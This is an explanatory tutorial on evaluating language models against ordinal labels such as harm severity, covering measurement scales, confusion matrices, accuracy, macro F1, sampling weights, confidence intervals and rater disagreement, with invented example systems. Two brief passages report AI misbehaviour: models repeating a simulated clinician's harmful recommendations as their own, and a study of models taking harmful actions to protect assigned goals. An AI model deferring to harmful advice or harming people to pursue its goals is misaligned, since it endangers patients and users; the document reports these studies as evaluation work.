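# Evaluating language models on ordinal labels with confusion matrices, mean absolute error and discrimination curves

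## Ordinal labels, encoders and decoders

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text. People often use one to sort texts into categories, and many sets of categories have an order. For example, a content filter grades a message's harm as safe, low, medium or high, a teacher grades an essay, and a customer leaves between one and five stars. A label from an ordered set is called an ordinal label, and its possible values are called levels. Evaluating a model on ordinal labels means comparing the level it assigns to each text with a reference level, usually one that people chose. The order matters because some errors are larger than others. Grading a death threat as safe when it should be high is much worse than grading it as medium. The usual tools are the confusion matrix, which counts the texts with each combination of reference and predicted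 level; the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two levels; and discrimination curves, which show how well a model separates more serious items from less serious ones as a threshold moves.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

The vocabulary of scales comes from a dispute about whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years without agreeing. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by which relations among the numerals are meaningful.

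On a nominal scale the numerals only tell things apart. Football shirts are Stevens's example: a team could swap the numbers 4 and 9 and lose nothing. An ordinal scale adds rank. Minerals have a hardness scale on which a higher number means a harder mineral, but the gap between 3 and 4 need not match the gap between 8 and 9, so any renumbering that keeps the order serves just as well. An interval scale adds equal steps. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and it still does in Fahrenheit, where the three readings become 50, 68 and 86. (Stevens also describes ratio scales, such as length, which have a true zero.)

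We can therefore test any statistic by checking whether its comparisons stay the same under every renumbering that keeps the order. For example, suppose two batches of three texts are graded for harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The first batch has levels 0, 1 and 3, and the second has 2, 2 and 2. The means are 1.33 and 2, so the second batch looks worse. If severe is numbered 10 instead of 3, the order is the same, but the first batch's mean rises to 3.67 and that batch looks worse. The medians are 1 and 2 under both numberings, so the second batch has the higher median either way.

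Stevens concluded that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he declined to ban them because they had often led to fruitful results in practice. Statisticians have objected to his scheme as a whole. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software took it as a guide without addressing criticisms as old as the scheme. An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute, but anyone who averages levels is assuming how far apart they are and should know what that assumption is.

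The steps between ordinal labels can be far from equal, as with harm severity. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses four reference points for harm: a ten-minute wait for a non-urgent online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury, and the deaths of one hundred people. Numbering these harms 0 to 3 makes them look evenly spaced. The study estimates each harm's severity from comparisons between pairs of harms instead of relying on such numbers.

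Most harm scales in use only rank their levels, without specifying how far apart they are. Microsoft grades text and images in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), on the safety of chatbot advice, uses seven levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and puts both death and complete financial ruin in the top level.

Ordinal harm labels can show how a model's behavior changes with severity, while a yes-or-no label gives only one rate per model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models real case records along with a simulated clinician's misguided advice, and counted how often the models repeated the harmful steps as their own recommendations. Expert clinicians had graded each step as mild, moderate, severe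 or death, following a World Health Organization framework. Fourteen of the 21 configurations repeated fewer steps as the severity rose. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mild steps and 25.9% of those graded death, while GPT-4o repeated 89.8% and 77.8%.

The levels of an ordinal scale may be in the wrong order, or may rank something other than what the scale is meant to measure. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a five-level scale for requests and responses from the verdicts of three existing safety classifiers, running from unanimous "safe" to unanimous "unsafe" with split votes between. The scale appears to rank agreement among classifiers, so to test whether it also ranks risk, they showed people pairs of items and asked which was riskier. People picked the higher-level item 61.8% of the time when the items were one level apart and 80.2% of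 the time when they were two or more levels apart. Most of the remaining answers were ties. These results support the order, though neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. A fixed scale also compresses harms that overlap or vary between cultures, a limitation that *Calling the Bluff* (2026), on detecting harmful chats, acknowledges in its own severity levels.

Assigning ordinal labels is thus a different task from classification, ranking and value prediction, as Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*. Sorting items into unordered classes counts every error equally, but mistaking a positive review for a negative one is worse than mistaking it for a neutral one. Ranking considers only the order of the items. If the true levels of three items are high, low and very low, a system that labels them very high, high and low has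 ranked them perfectly even though every label is wrong. Predicting a value assumes known distances between levels, but these are unknown on a scale for reviewing papers that runs from strong accept to strong reject.

### What an encoder and a decoder do with a text

Encoders and decoders are two kinds of language model commonly used to assign ordinal labels. Both split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a list of numbers, and update those lists through many layers. They differ in attention, the mechanism that updates a token's numbers using information from other tokens. Each token in an encoder can use the text on both sides of it, while each token in a decoder can use only the text before it. Encoders usually learn by filling in hidden words and decoders by predicting the next token, which is why decoders can generate text.

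In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) isolated this difference by training five pairs of models, each with one encoder and one decoder, on the same data with the same recipe. The models ranged from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoders did better at classification and document retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. Training the decoders further on the encoder's objective did not close the gap. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a converted decoder with 1 billion. All of these models are small by the standards of commercial decoders, so the study leaves open how much greater size can make up for a difference in design.

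To make an encoder assign labels, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the model, that is, continues its training on labelled examples. The encoder condenses the text into a list of numbers *h*. The simplest output layer, a regression head, multiplies each entry of *h* by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The result is one real number per text. If the model is trained to predict 0, 1, 2 or 3 according to the true level, a text near "moderate" might get 1.8. These targets treat the steps between levels as equal. Another kind of layer returns one number per level and converts them into class probabilities that sum to 1. A third design keeps the single number but learns the boundaries between levels. The guard model that Wang and colleagues trained places each item on a line of risk and fits four increasing thresholds for its five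 levels, so a level can be wide or narrow depending on the data.

A decoder can classify text without an added layer. The user prompts it with the text, a description of the levels and a request to choose one, and it generates an answer token by token. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating these numbers and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. If each level has a one-token name, rescaling those tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 gives class probabilities too.

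*Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier on this fact. It adds one special token per class instead of using numbers, because a digit may already occur in the text and a longer number may split into several tokens. The model can choose only among these special tokens. Training shuffles which token stands for which class, so the model must use the class descriptions in the prompt. An ordinary decoder can output any token, so it may reply with a paraphrase or a paragraph of explanation, and the evaluator then needs a rule for extracting the label.

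The two designs are harder to separate in deployed systems. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two safety filters built from decoders. One outputs its verdict as text, and the other uses an added classification head to check a response while another model is still generating it.

Whether encoders or decoders work better depends on the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted language models on every benchmark it tested, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) reports that its best decoders, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.2, clearly outscored every fine-tuned encoder on accuracy, although even the fastest decoder took 46 to 148 times as long per sentence. The first comparison covers tasks with fixed and well-specified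 labels, while the second covers emotions, which are harder to define. Emotions are also nominal, so neither result is much evidence about ordered levels. A team with an ordinal task has to test both kinds of model on its own labels, using measures that are fair to both a single predicted number and a set of class probabilities.

### Hard labels, scores and cuts

Encoders and decoders can both produce hard labels and scores. A hard label is the single level the system finally assigns. A score is a graded number that can rank items before someone applies a threshold. Suppose a regression head returns 0.6 for one text and 1.4 for another, and the evaluator rounds to the nearest level. Both texts get the hard label 1, so the labels no longer show that the model rated the second text as more serious.

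scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a widely used programming library, compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default for a yes-or-no question is to answer yes above a probability of 0.5, but in one of the guide's examples, for an insurance company, the best threshold is about 0.02. Moving the threshold leaves every probability as it was and changes many of the hard labels.

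On an ordered scale the threshold question takes a particular form. A cut splits the scale into "at least level *k*", which counts as positive, and "below level *k*", which counts as negative. A scale with *K* levels has *K* − 1 cuts, so four levels give three. Microsoft's filter settings are cuts in daily use: an administrator can have it flag content at low severity and higher, medium and higher, or high only. (The documentation describes the low setting as the least restrictive, although it flags the most content, so it pays to state a cut by the levels it includes.)

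Suppose a filter with its cut at "medium and higher" checks 100 messages, 10 of which are medium or high. It flags 17 messages, of which 8 are medium or high (true positives) and 9 are not (false positives). It misses 2 of the 10 (false negatives) and correctly leaves 81 messages unflagged (true negatives).

| Measure | Meaning | In this count |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are positive | 10 / 100 = 10% |
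| True positive rate, also called recall | share of the positives that the system flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| False positive rate | share of the negatives that the system flags | 9 / 90 = 10% |
| Precision | share of the flagged items that are positive | 8 / 17 = 47% |

Google's teaching material calls the two rates the probability of detection and the probability of false alarm. Each rate is calculated within one true group, while precision is calculated only over the items the system flagged. That is why precision can be under half here even though the false alarm rate is 10%.

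Moving the cut between safe and unsafe can change a system's apparent quality more than changing the system does. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results as F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. On user prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode differs between the benchmarks, probably because the people who labelled them drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

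### An invented test set

The following invented example illustrates the same measures. Of 1,000 texts, 700 have harm level 0 (none), 150 have level 1 (low), 100 have level 2 (moderate) and 50 have level 3 (severe). Prevalence is therefore 30% at the cut "at least low", 15% at "at least moderate" and 5% at "severe". The two systems, A and B, are also invented, and each gives every text one hard label.

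System A:

| True level | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 none | 630 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 low | 40 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 moderate | 5 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 severe | 0 | 5 | 25 | 20 |

System B:

| True level | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 none | 670 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 low | 90 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 moderate | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
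| 3 severe | 15 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

Each row holds the texts of one true level, and each column holds the texts that received one predicted level. In system A's table, the 35 in the row "2 moderate" and the column "Predicted 1" means that A gave the label "low" to 35 texts whose true level is moderate.

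## Why accuracy misleads on ordered classes

Accuracy is the share of items whose predicted level equals the true level. In a confusion matrix, it is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total. Systems A and B from the invented test set each label 780 of 1,000 texts correctly, so both score 0.78. This tie is misleading because accuracy ignores how far each wrong prediction is from the true level. Competition organisers have often used measures that ignore the order of the levels. Amigó and colleagues list ordinal tasks whose organisers scored entries by accuracy, F1 or average recall.

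### Near misses and wide misses

Each system makes 220 errors. A puts 20 texts two or more levels away from the truth, and B puts 83. B's 83 include 65 moderate or severe texts that it marked "none", a mistake A made 5 times. A filter built on B would let through 13 times as many of these texts as a filter built on A.

Accuracy is the same for both because an exact match counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0. Amigó and colleagues propose a requirement called ordinal monotonicity, which accuracy fails. If some predictions move closer to the true level and the others stay the same, the score should rise. Suppose a developer improves B so that it marks the 15 severe texts it had marked "none" as "moderate". The new labels are still wrong but much closer to the true level, yet accuracy stays at 0.78.

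### The common level

In the invented test set, 70% of the texts are harmless, so a classifier that always answers "none" scores 0.70. An accuracy of 0.78 is only 0.08 above this baseline. The baseline rises as serious cases get rarer. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

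Recent models can be less accurate than a constant answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automatic graders with human ratings on public data sets. On one of these, HelpSteer2, which holds ratings of chatbot replies, a constant answer matched the human label 60.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna matched it 39.2% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 54.6%. Accuracy alone would therefore rank the constant answer above all three models. But the models' agreement with the raters, corrected for chance and with errors weighted by squared distance, was between 0.29 and 0.34, while a constant answer scores exactly 0 on that measure, so the models' ratings carried some information about the replies.

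The floor also depends on the number of levels, so accuracies from different scales are not comparable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested how the decoder Qwen3-8B responds to changes in the prompt and the task. Reducing the number of classes from five to three raised its accuracy by 25.0 points, and reducing it to two raised accuracy by 43.9. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, rose by only about 0.025 in both cases. The model was barely better at ordering the texts, but it had fewer wrong classes to choose from.

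### Renaming the levels

Suppose someone swaps the names "low" and "severe" in both the reference labels and the predictions. The scale now runs none, severe, moderate, low, which is not a sensible order. This swaps two rows of the confusion matrix and the two matching columns. Every diagonal cell stays on the diagonal and keeps its row and column totals, so accuracy does not change.

Several common measures use nothing else. Accuracy needs only the diagonal and the grand total. F1 for a single level is

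F1 = 2 × diagonal cell / (row total + column total)

and macro F1 is the plain mean of these values over the levels. Unweighted kappa, or Cohen's kappa, corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (accuracy − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the expected accuracy if the system kept its count of each label but assigned the labels to items at random. It equals the sum, over all levels, of each level's share of the true labels times its share of the predictions.

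The swap therefore changes none of the three measures. A still has an accuracy of 0.78, a macro F1 of 0.592 and a kappa of 0.549, even though the number of texts it puts two or more levels off rises from 20 to 120. The measures would be the same under any of the 24 possible orderings of the four levels, so they contain no information about the order.

Renumbering "severe" from 3 to 10 can reverse a comparison of means, as the earlier example of two batches showed, but it doesn't change accuracy. This is an advantage, but accuracy also stays the same when a renumbering scrambles the order of the levels. Amigó and colleagues find the same combination in macro-averaged accuracy, class-averaged F1 and kappa, which assume no distances between levels but fail ordinal monotonicity.

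Kappa is 0.549 for A and 0.455 for B. They differ because B answers "none" 825 times and A only 675 times, not because B's misses are wider. Most texts are harmless, so B would match more of them by chance (*e* is 0.60 for B and 0.51 for A), which gives it a lower kappa at the same accuracy.

### Two repairs: within-one accuracy and macro F1

Within-one accuracy, also called off-by-one or close accuracy, counts a prediction as correct if it is at most one level from the true label. The table compares it with the other measures for A, B and two trivial classifiers.

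| Measure | A | B | Always "none" | Always "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.150 |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| Macro F1 | 0.592 | 0.583 | 0.206 | 0.065 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0 | 0 |

Within-one accuracy does put A ahead of B. But always answering "low" scores 0.950, which beats B, because only the 50 severe texts are more than one level away from "low". On a three-level scale, always choosing the middle level scores 100%. Such high baselines leave little room for real systems to differ. On one set of dialogue replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that every automatic grader had a within-one accuracy between 98.6% and 99.5%, although exact accuracy ranged from 58.8% to 69.4%. The measure was more useful on their learner essays, where it ranged from 61.7% to 98.0%.

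B's average of 0.917 also hides which levels B does poorly on, because it mostly reflects the harmless texts. B is within one level on 98.6% of the harmless texts and 96.7% of the low ones, but on only 50% of the moderate texts and 64% of the severe ones.

Balancing the levels does not fully fix this. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings per level. GPT-5 was within one level 92% of the time, and the best model trained for the task 91%. But GPT-5's average error was 0.67 levels, against 0.52 for the trained model, and the difference was mostly at the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and gave a 5 to only 22% of those that should have scored 5.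 Within-one accuracy counts nearly all of these errors as correct. When the researchers added 30 scored examples to the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on the top level rose from 22% to 52%, but its within-one accuracy rose only from 92% to 94%.

Macro F1 accounts for rare levels by counting each level equally, however few texts it has. Always answering "none" therefore scores 0.206 on macro F1, compared with 0.70 on accuracy. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the texts first, so it is identical to accuracy when each text has one true label and one prediction. McKinney and colleagues ask researchers to report which average they used.

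Macro F1 still does not account for the distance between levels, and A and B are again almost tied, at 0.592 and 0.583. It can even fall when predictions improve. The improved version of B marks those 15 severe texts "moderate" instead of "none", yet its macro F1 falls to 0.575. The 15 texts are now false positives for "moderate", which has few correct predictions to offset them, and removing them from the large "none" column makes up for only part of the loss. Within-one accuracy rises to 0.932, but it would have stayed at 0.917 if B had marked the 15 texts "low", even though "low" is closer to "severe" than "none" is.

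### The same model trained two ways

The choice of measure matters because the measures often disagree about which system is better. Chen, Courtland and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration in *Error-Sensitive Evaluation for Ordinal Target Variables*. They trained one transformer architecture in two ways. The classifier had one output per level, and its training treated all wrong levels alike. The ordinal version had *K* − 1 yes-or-no outputs, one for each cut. A prediction three levels off gets three of those answers wrong, while a prediction one level off gets one wrong, so training penalises larger errors more.

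They used four data sets: film reviews by four critics, IMDb user reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST-5), and tweets rated for how specific they were. The table gives accuracy and macro F1 in percent, mean squared error (the average squared distance between predicted and true rating, where lower is better), and Spearman's correlation.

| Data set | Levels | Training | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Mean squared error | Spearman |
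|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' reviews | 4 | classifier | 50.4 | 43.9 | 0.577 | 0.611 |
| | | ordinal | 56.9 | 55.3 | 0.491 | 0.684 |
| IMDb | 8 | classifier | 35.0 | 28.1 | 3.878 | 0.719 |
| | | ordinal | 31.2 | 27.8 | 2.855 | 0.763 |
| SST-5 | 5 | classifier | 33.2 | 29.9 | 2.520 | 0.308 |
| | | ordinal | 31.3 | 29.4 | 2.051 | 0.362 |
| Tweet specificity | 4 | classifier | 59.5 | 37.4 | 0.438 | 0.502 |
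| | | ordinal | 64.2 | 50.0 | 0.367 | 0.591 |

The ordinal version had lower squared error and higher rank correlation on all four datasets. But the classifier had higher accuracy and F1 on IMDb and SST-5, so a team choosing by those metrics would have picked the model with larger errors. When Chen and colleagues merged IMDb's eight ratings into negative (1 to 4) and positive (7 to 10), the ordinal version got 86.7% right and the classifier got 79.9%. The classifier therefore confused bad reviews with good ones more often, even though it predicted the exact rating more often.

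These models were weak even for 2021, when baselines on SST-5 typically exceeded 40%, because Chen and colleagues skipped pre-training to keep the comparison clean. But the same pattern appears in newer work. For *SampleMix*, Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025) needed to grade the quality of training documents from 0 to 10. They had GPT-4o grade 420,000 documents, fine-tuned a pre-trained encoder on 410,000 of them, once as a classifier and once as an ordinal model, and tested both on the remaining 10,000. The classifier was exactly right on 56.14% of the test documents and the ordinal model on 55.94%, but the ordinal model's mean squared error was about a fifth lower, at 1.57 against 1.95.

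Accuracy and average error can favor different methods even without retraining the model. Rao and Callison-Burch queried Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers, once for its most probable level and once for its average level, rounded. On rated dialogue turns, the most probable level was exactly right more often (50.1% against 48.0%), but its average error was larger (0.64 levels against 0.58). The accuracy gap is too small to be statistically clear, so this is weaker evidence than the IMDb result.

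The choice of measure seems to matter less for better models. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, compared training objectives and found that the standard classification objective generally did best on F1, while one that penalises distance did best on ordinal measures. The contrast was clear for TinyBERT, a very small encoder, and faint for the larger BERT-base. They expect it to be minimal for much bigger models. A perfect model scores perfectly on every measure, so the results should differ less between measures as errors become rare. They can differ much more for graders that are right about half the time, like several in Rao and Callison-Burch's study.

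### When exact match is the right measure

Accuracy is sometimes exactly what an evaluator needs. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) uses a general formula that shows when. The evaluator first writes down a cost *c* for each combination of true and predicted level, and then averages it over the *N* items:

average cost = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(true level, predicted level)

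If a correct label gets a penalty of 0 and any wrong label gets a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 1 minus the accuracy. A and B both average 0.22, so they perform equally well under this penalty.

When a support desk sends each of four urgency levels to a different team, a misrouted message needs one transfer, which takes the same time whichever team received it. The levels are still ordered, but a wide miss is no worse than a near miss. Within-one accuracy would be harmful here because it would count some misrouted messages as correct. The evaluator should still report the 0.70 that a constant answer would score.

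Harm filters rarely take a different action for each severity level. If a filter blocks everything from "moderate" up, confusing moderate with severe doesn't change what the user sees, but confusing low with moderate does. Exact match counts all errors equally, so it is too strict about confusing moderate with severe and, if missing harmful content is the greater worry, too lenient about marking a severe message "none".

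## Choosing test items and checking the reference labels

The comparison of systems A and B so far has used 1,000 given texts with known true levels. In practice, an evaluator has to choose the texts and get people to label them, and both steps can change which system looks better.

### Natural and balanced samples

A natural sample contains each level as often as it occurs in use, so its averages describe what users will see, but it has few severe texts. A level-balanced sample has the same number of texts from each level. If there are four levels and 5% of texts in use are severe, a balanced set of 1,000 texts would have 250 severe ones instead of 50, so it gives a much more precise estimate of how a system labels them.

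Balancing also changes every average over the whole set. Model A correctly labels 90% of the harmless texts, 53% of the low ones, 50% of the moderate ones and 40% of the severe ones, while B correctly labels 96%, 33%, 30% and 60%. Both have an accuracy of 0.78 on the natural set, but with the same rates on a balanced set, A's accuracy would be 0.58 and B's 0.55.

To get back to natural frequencies, the evaluator gives each text a weight that depends on its true level:

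weight = natural share of the level / share of the level in the sample

Here a harmless text gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8, and low, moderate and severe texts get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing the total weight of the texts that A labels correctly by the total weight of all texts gives 0.78 again. The same weights apply to every cell of the confusion matrix. Weighting matters most for precision, which falls as positives get rarer.

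Weighting test items to match the natural share of each level requires an estimate of those shares. The test sets in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) were half positive and half negative, but only 4.87% of the people in the original stroke data were positive. The paper therefore used the original data to estimate the unknown rate in deployment, and gave each positive a weight of about 0.10 and each negative about 1.90. Weights correct only the mix of levels, so they can't help if the severe texts in the sample come from a public archive and are more blatant than those a filter will process.

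Ignoring the difference between a balanced sample and one with natural class frequencies can reverse a conclusion. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tested a model on images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with 200 images per class. One measure, which summarises accuracy when the model may skip its least certain answers, was 0.18 on the balanced images and 0.32 on the other images from the same collection. The balanced sample over-represented the classes that the model got wrong. One of the study's conclusions reversed at natural frequencies, and the researchers now state the sample type for each number in every table.

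Nobody can balance a sample by level before the texts are labelled, but a rough guess at each text's level will do instead. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used simulations to compare two ways of checking a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages. One drew 600 paragraphs at random. The other drew 60 from each of ten groups, which brought in more of the likely positives, and weighted the groups back to their true sizes. Both methods were accurate on average, but the grouped estimates of recall varied only a little over a third as much. The drawback of grouping is that a severe text in the "probably harmless" group carries a large weight, so one or two such texts can change the result a lot.

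### Keeping related items together and thresholds fixed

Evaluators usually divide labelled texts into training data for fitting the model, validation data for choices such as thresholds, and test data for the final result. Splitting at random is risky when texts are related. If one person wrote 30 threats in the same style and 20 of them are in the training data, the model can score well on the other 10 by recognising the author. Splitting by author, patient, exam question or source document avoids this problem. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), on detecting abuse of AI services, avoids random splits because the same account or campaign could appear on both sides of the split. It also gives rare classes extra weight during training but keeps all classes at their true frequencies in the validation and test data.

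With a decoder, any worked examples in the prompt count as training data and must come from the training split. The evaluator also cannot see all of the model's pre-training data. McKinney and colleagues warn that published case reports, though convenient as test cases, may have been in that data. They also warn about information recorded after the time of the prediction. A test of whether a model can spot sepsis shouldn't include the antibiotics that the patient received afterwards.

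The evaluator should fix cuts and thresholds before looking at the test results. If an evaluator tries twenty thresholds on the test set and reports the best score, part of that score is due to chance, and with only 50 severe texts that part can be large.

A small validation set can help a lot. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000. Most graded too harshly. Their typical error (root mean squared error) was 191 points. Shifting each model's scores by its average error on 10 human-graded essays cut this to 167 on separate essays, and using 100 cut it to 160. At a pass mark of 600, the model Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the shift and 10% after it, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%.

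Such corrections hold only for the model version they were fitted to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a threshold tuned on the older version would have been badly off for the newer one.

### How many items carry a result

A's accuracy of 0.78 rests on 1,000 texts, but its result on severe texts rests on 50, of which it finds 20. B finds 30. An interval around each share indicates how far it might move with a different sample of texts. The Wilson interval, a common choice for shares, is

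(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), breaks down on small samples. If a system finds 0 of 10 severe texts, the simple interval has no width at all, while Wilson's runs from 0 to 0.28.

| Result | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
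|---|---|---|
| A, all texts correct | 780 / 1,000 = 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| A, severe texts found | 20 / 50 = 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| B, severe texts found | 30 / 50 = 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.72 |

With 250 severe texts, A's second interval would shrink to between 0.34 and 0.46. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 around a share near one half takes about 380 severe texts, and a natural sample would need about 7,600 texts to contain that many. This calculation is worth doing before paying for labels.

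### Comparing two systems on the same items

The intervals for A and B overlap between 0.46 and 0.54, which people often read as "no real difference". That reading is too cautious here, because both systems labelled the same 50 texts. The uncertainty in the difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and separate intervals leave out the last term. If some severe texts are easy for both systems and others are hard for both, the two results rise and fall together from sample to sample. The covariance is then positive and the difference is steadier than either result alone.

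A paired bootstrap takes this into account and works for almost any measure:

1. Make a table with one row per text, holding its true level, A's label and B's label.
2. Draw 1,000 rows at random with replacement, so that some texts appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the measure for A and for B on these same rows, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
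5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) follows this procedure with 1,000 rounds and counts a difference as significant if the interval excludes zero.

The answer depends on which severe texts each system found, and the confusion matrices of A and B don't record this. The next table shows the results of resampling the 50 severe texts under three possible overlaps between the texts A found and those B found. The last column comes from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the texts that one system found and the other missed. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split those texts at least this unevenly.

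| Found by both | Only by A | Only by B | 95% interval for B − A | McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −0.08 to 0.48 | 0.20 |

The shares are 0.40 and 0.60 in every row, but the evidence ranges from strong to weak. An evaluator should therefore store every prediction, not just the totals. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that precision depends on how many predictions differ, not on the size of the test set. When fewer than ten differ, it relies on McNemar's exact test rather than the bootstrap.

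If some items are related, such as 40 texts by one author, step 2 should draw whole authors instead of single texts. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared pairs of research proposals written by language models, with six pairs from each of 200 groups. Resampling whole groups gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling pairs, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 rounds.

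A difference that isn't significant may still be large. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a probability-only model like Perplexity's Decider, with three language models in 27 paired comparisons. In eight, the interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero, and four of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another eight, the interval showed that the two accuracies were within 5 points of each other. The remaining 11 intervals were too wide to show either result, so it would be a mistake to count those comparisons as ties.

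### Human disagreement as a ceiling

All these calculations treat the reference labels as correct, but people disagree about ordinal labels, often by a lot. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, four annotators reached agreement of only 0.43 to 0.56 on severity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so they disagreed mainly about how strict to be.

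The rule for merging several ratings can determine many labels. In the learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. A model that chose the lower level for those essays got no credit, although that level was just as close to the average rating.

A model's error is hard to interpret without the human raters' error on the same texts and the same measure, such as mean absolute error or weighted kappa (chance-corrected agreement that counts larger errors more). Comparing the model with the raters' average but the raters with each other favors the model, because averaging removes some of the noise from its target. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how strongly chatbot replies endorsed a user's view. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.40, while two models agreed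 with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The study warns against concluding that the models did better than the experts.

A fairer method holds out each rater in turn and compares both that rater and the model with the median of the other raters. Suppose three people rate a text 1, 2 and 2. The first rater is 1 level away from the median of the other two, and the second and third are each 0.5 away from theirs, so the mean human error is 0.67. A model that answers 2 is 0, 0.5 and 0.5 away from the same three medians, so its mean error is 0.33. Averaging each error over all texts gives the human error and the model error to report side by side.

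He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show that a model can look better than a human when its agreement with the raters' median is compared with the raters' agreement among themselves. Nine students had rated 124 pieces of code for readability. Mistral Large agreed with their median at 0.28, while the students agreed among themselves at 0.23. But a held-out student agreed with the median of the others at 0.40, although with so few items the gap between the model and the held-out student was not significant. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on this and two other software tasks, and all three models scored significantly below the held-out human on all six criteria.

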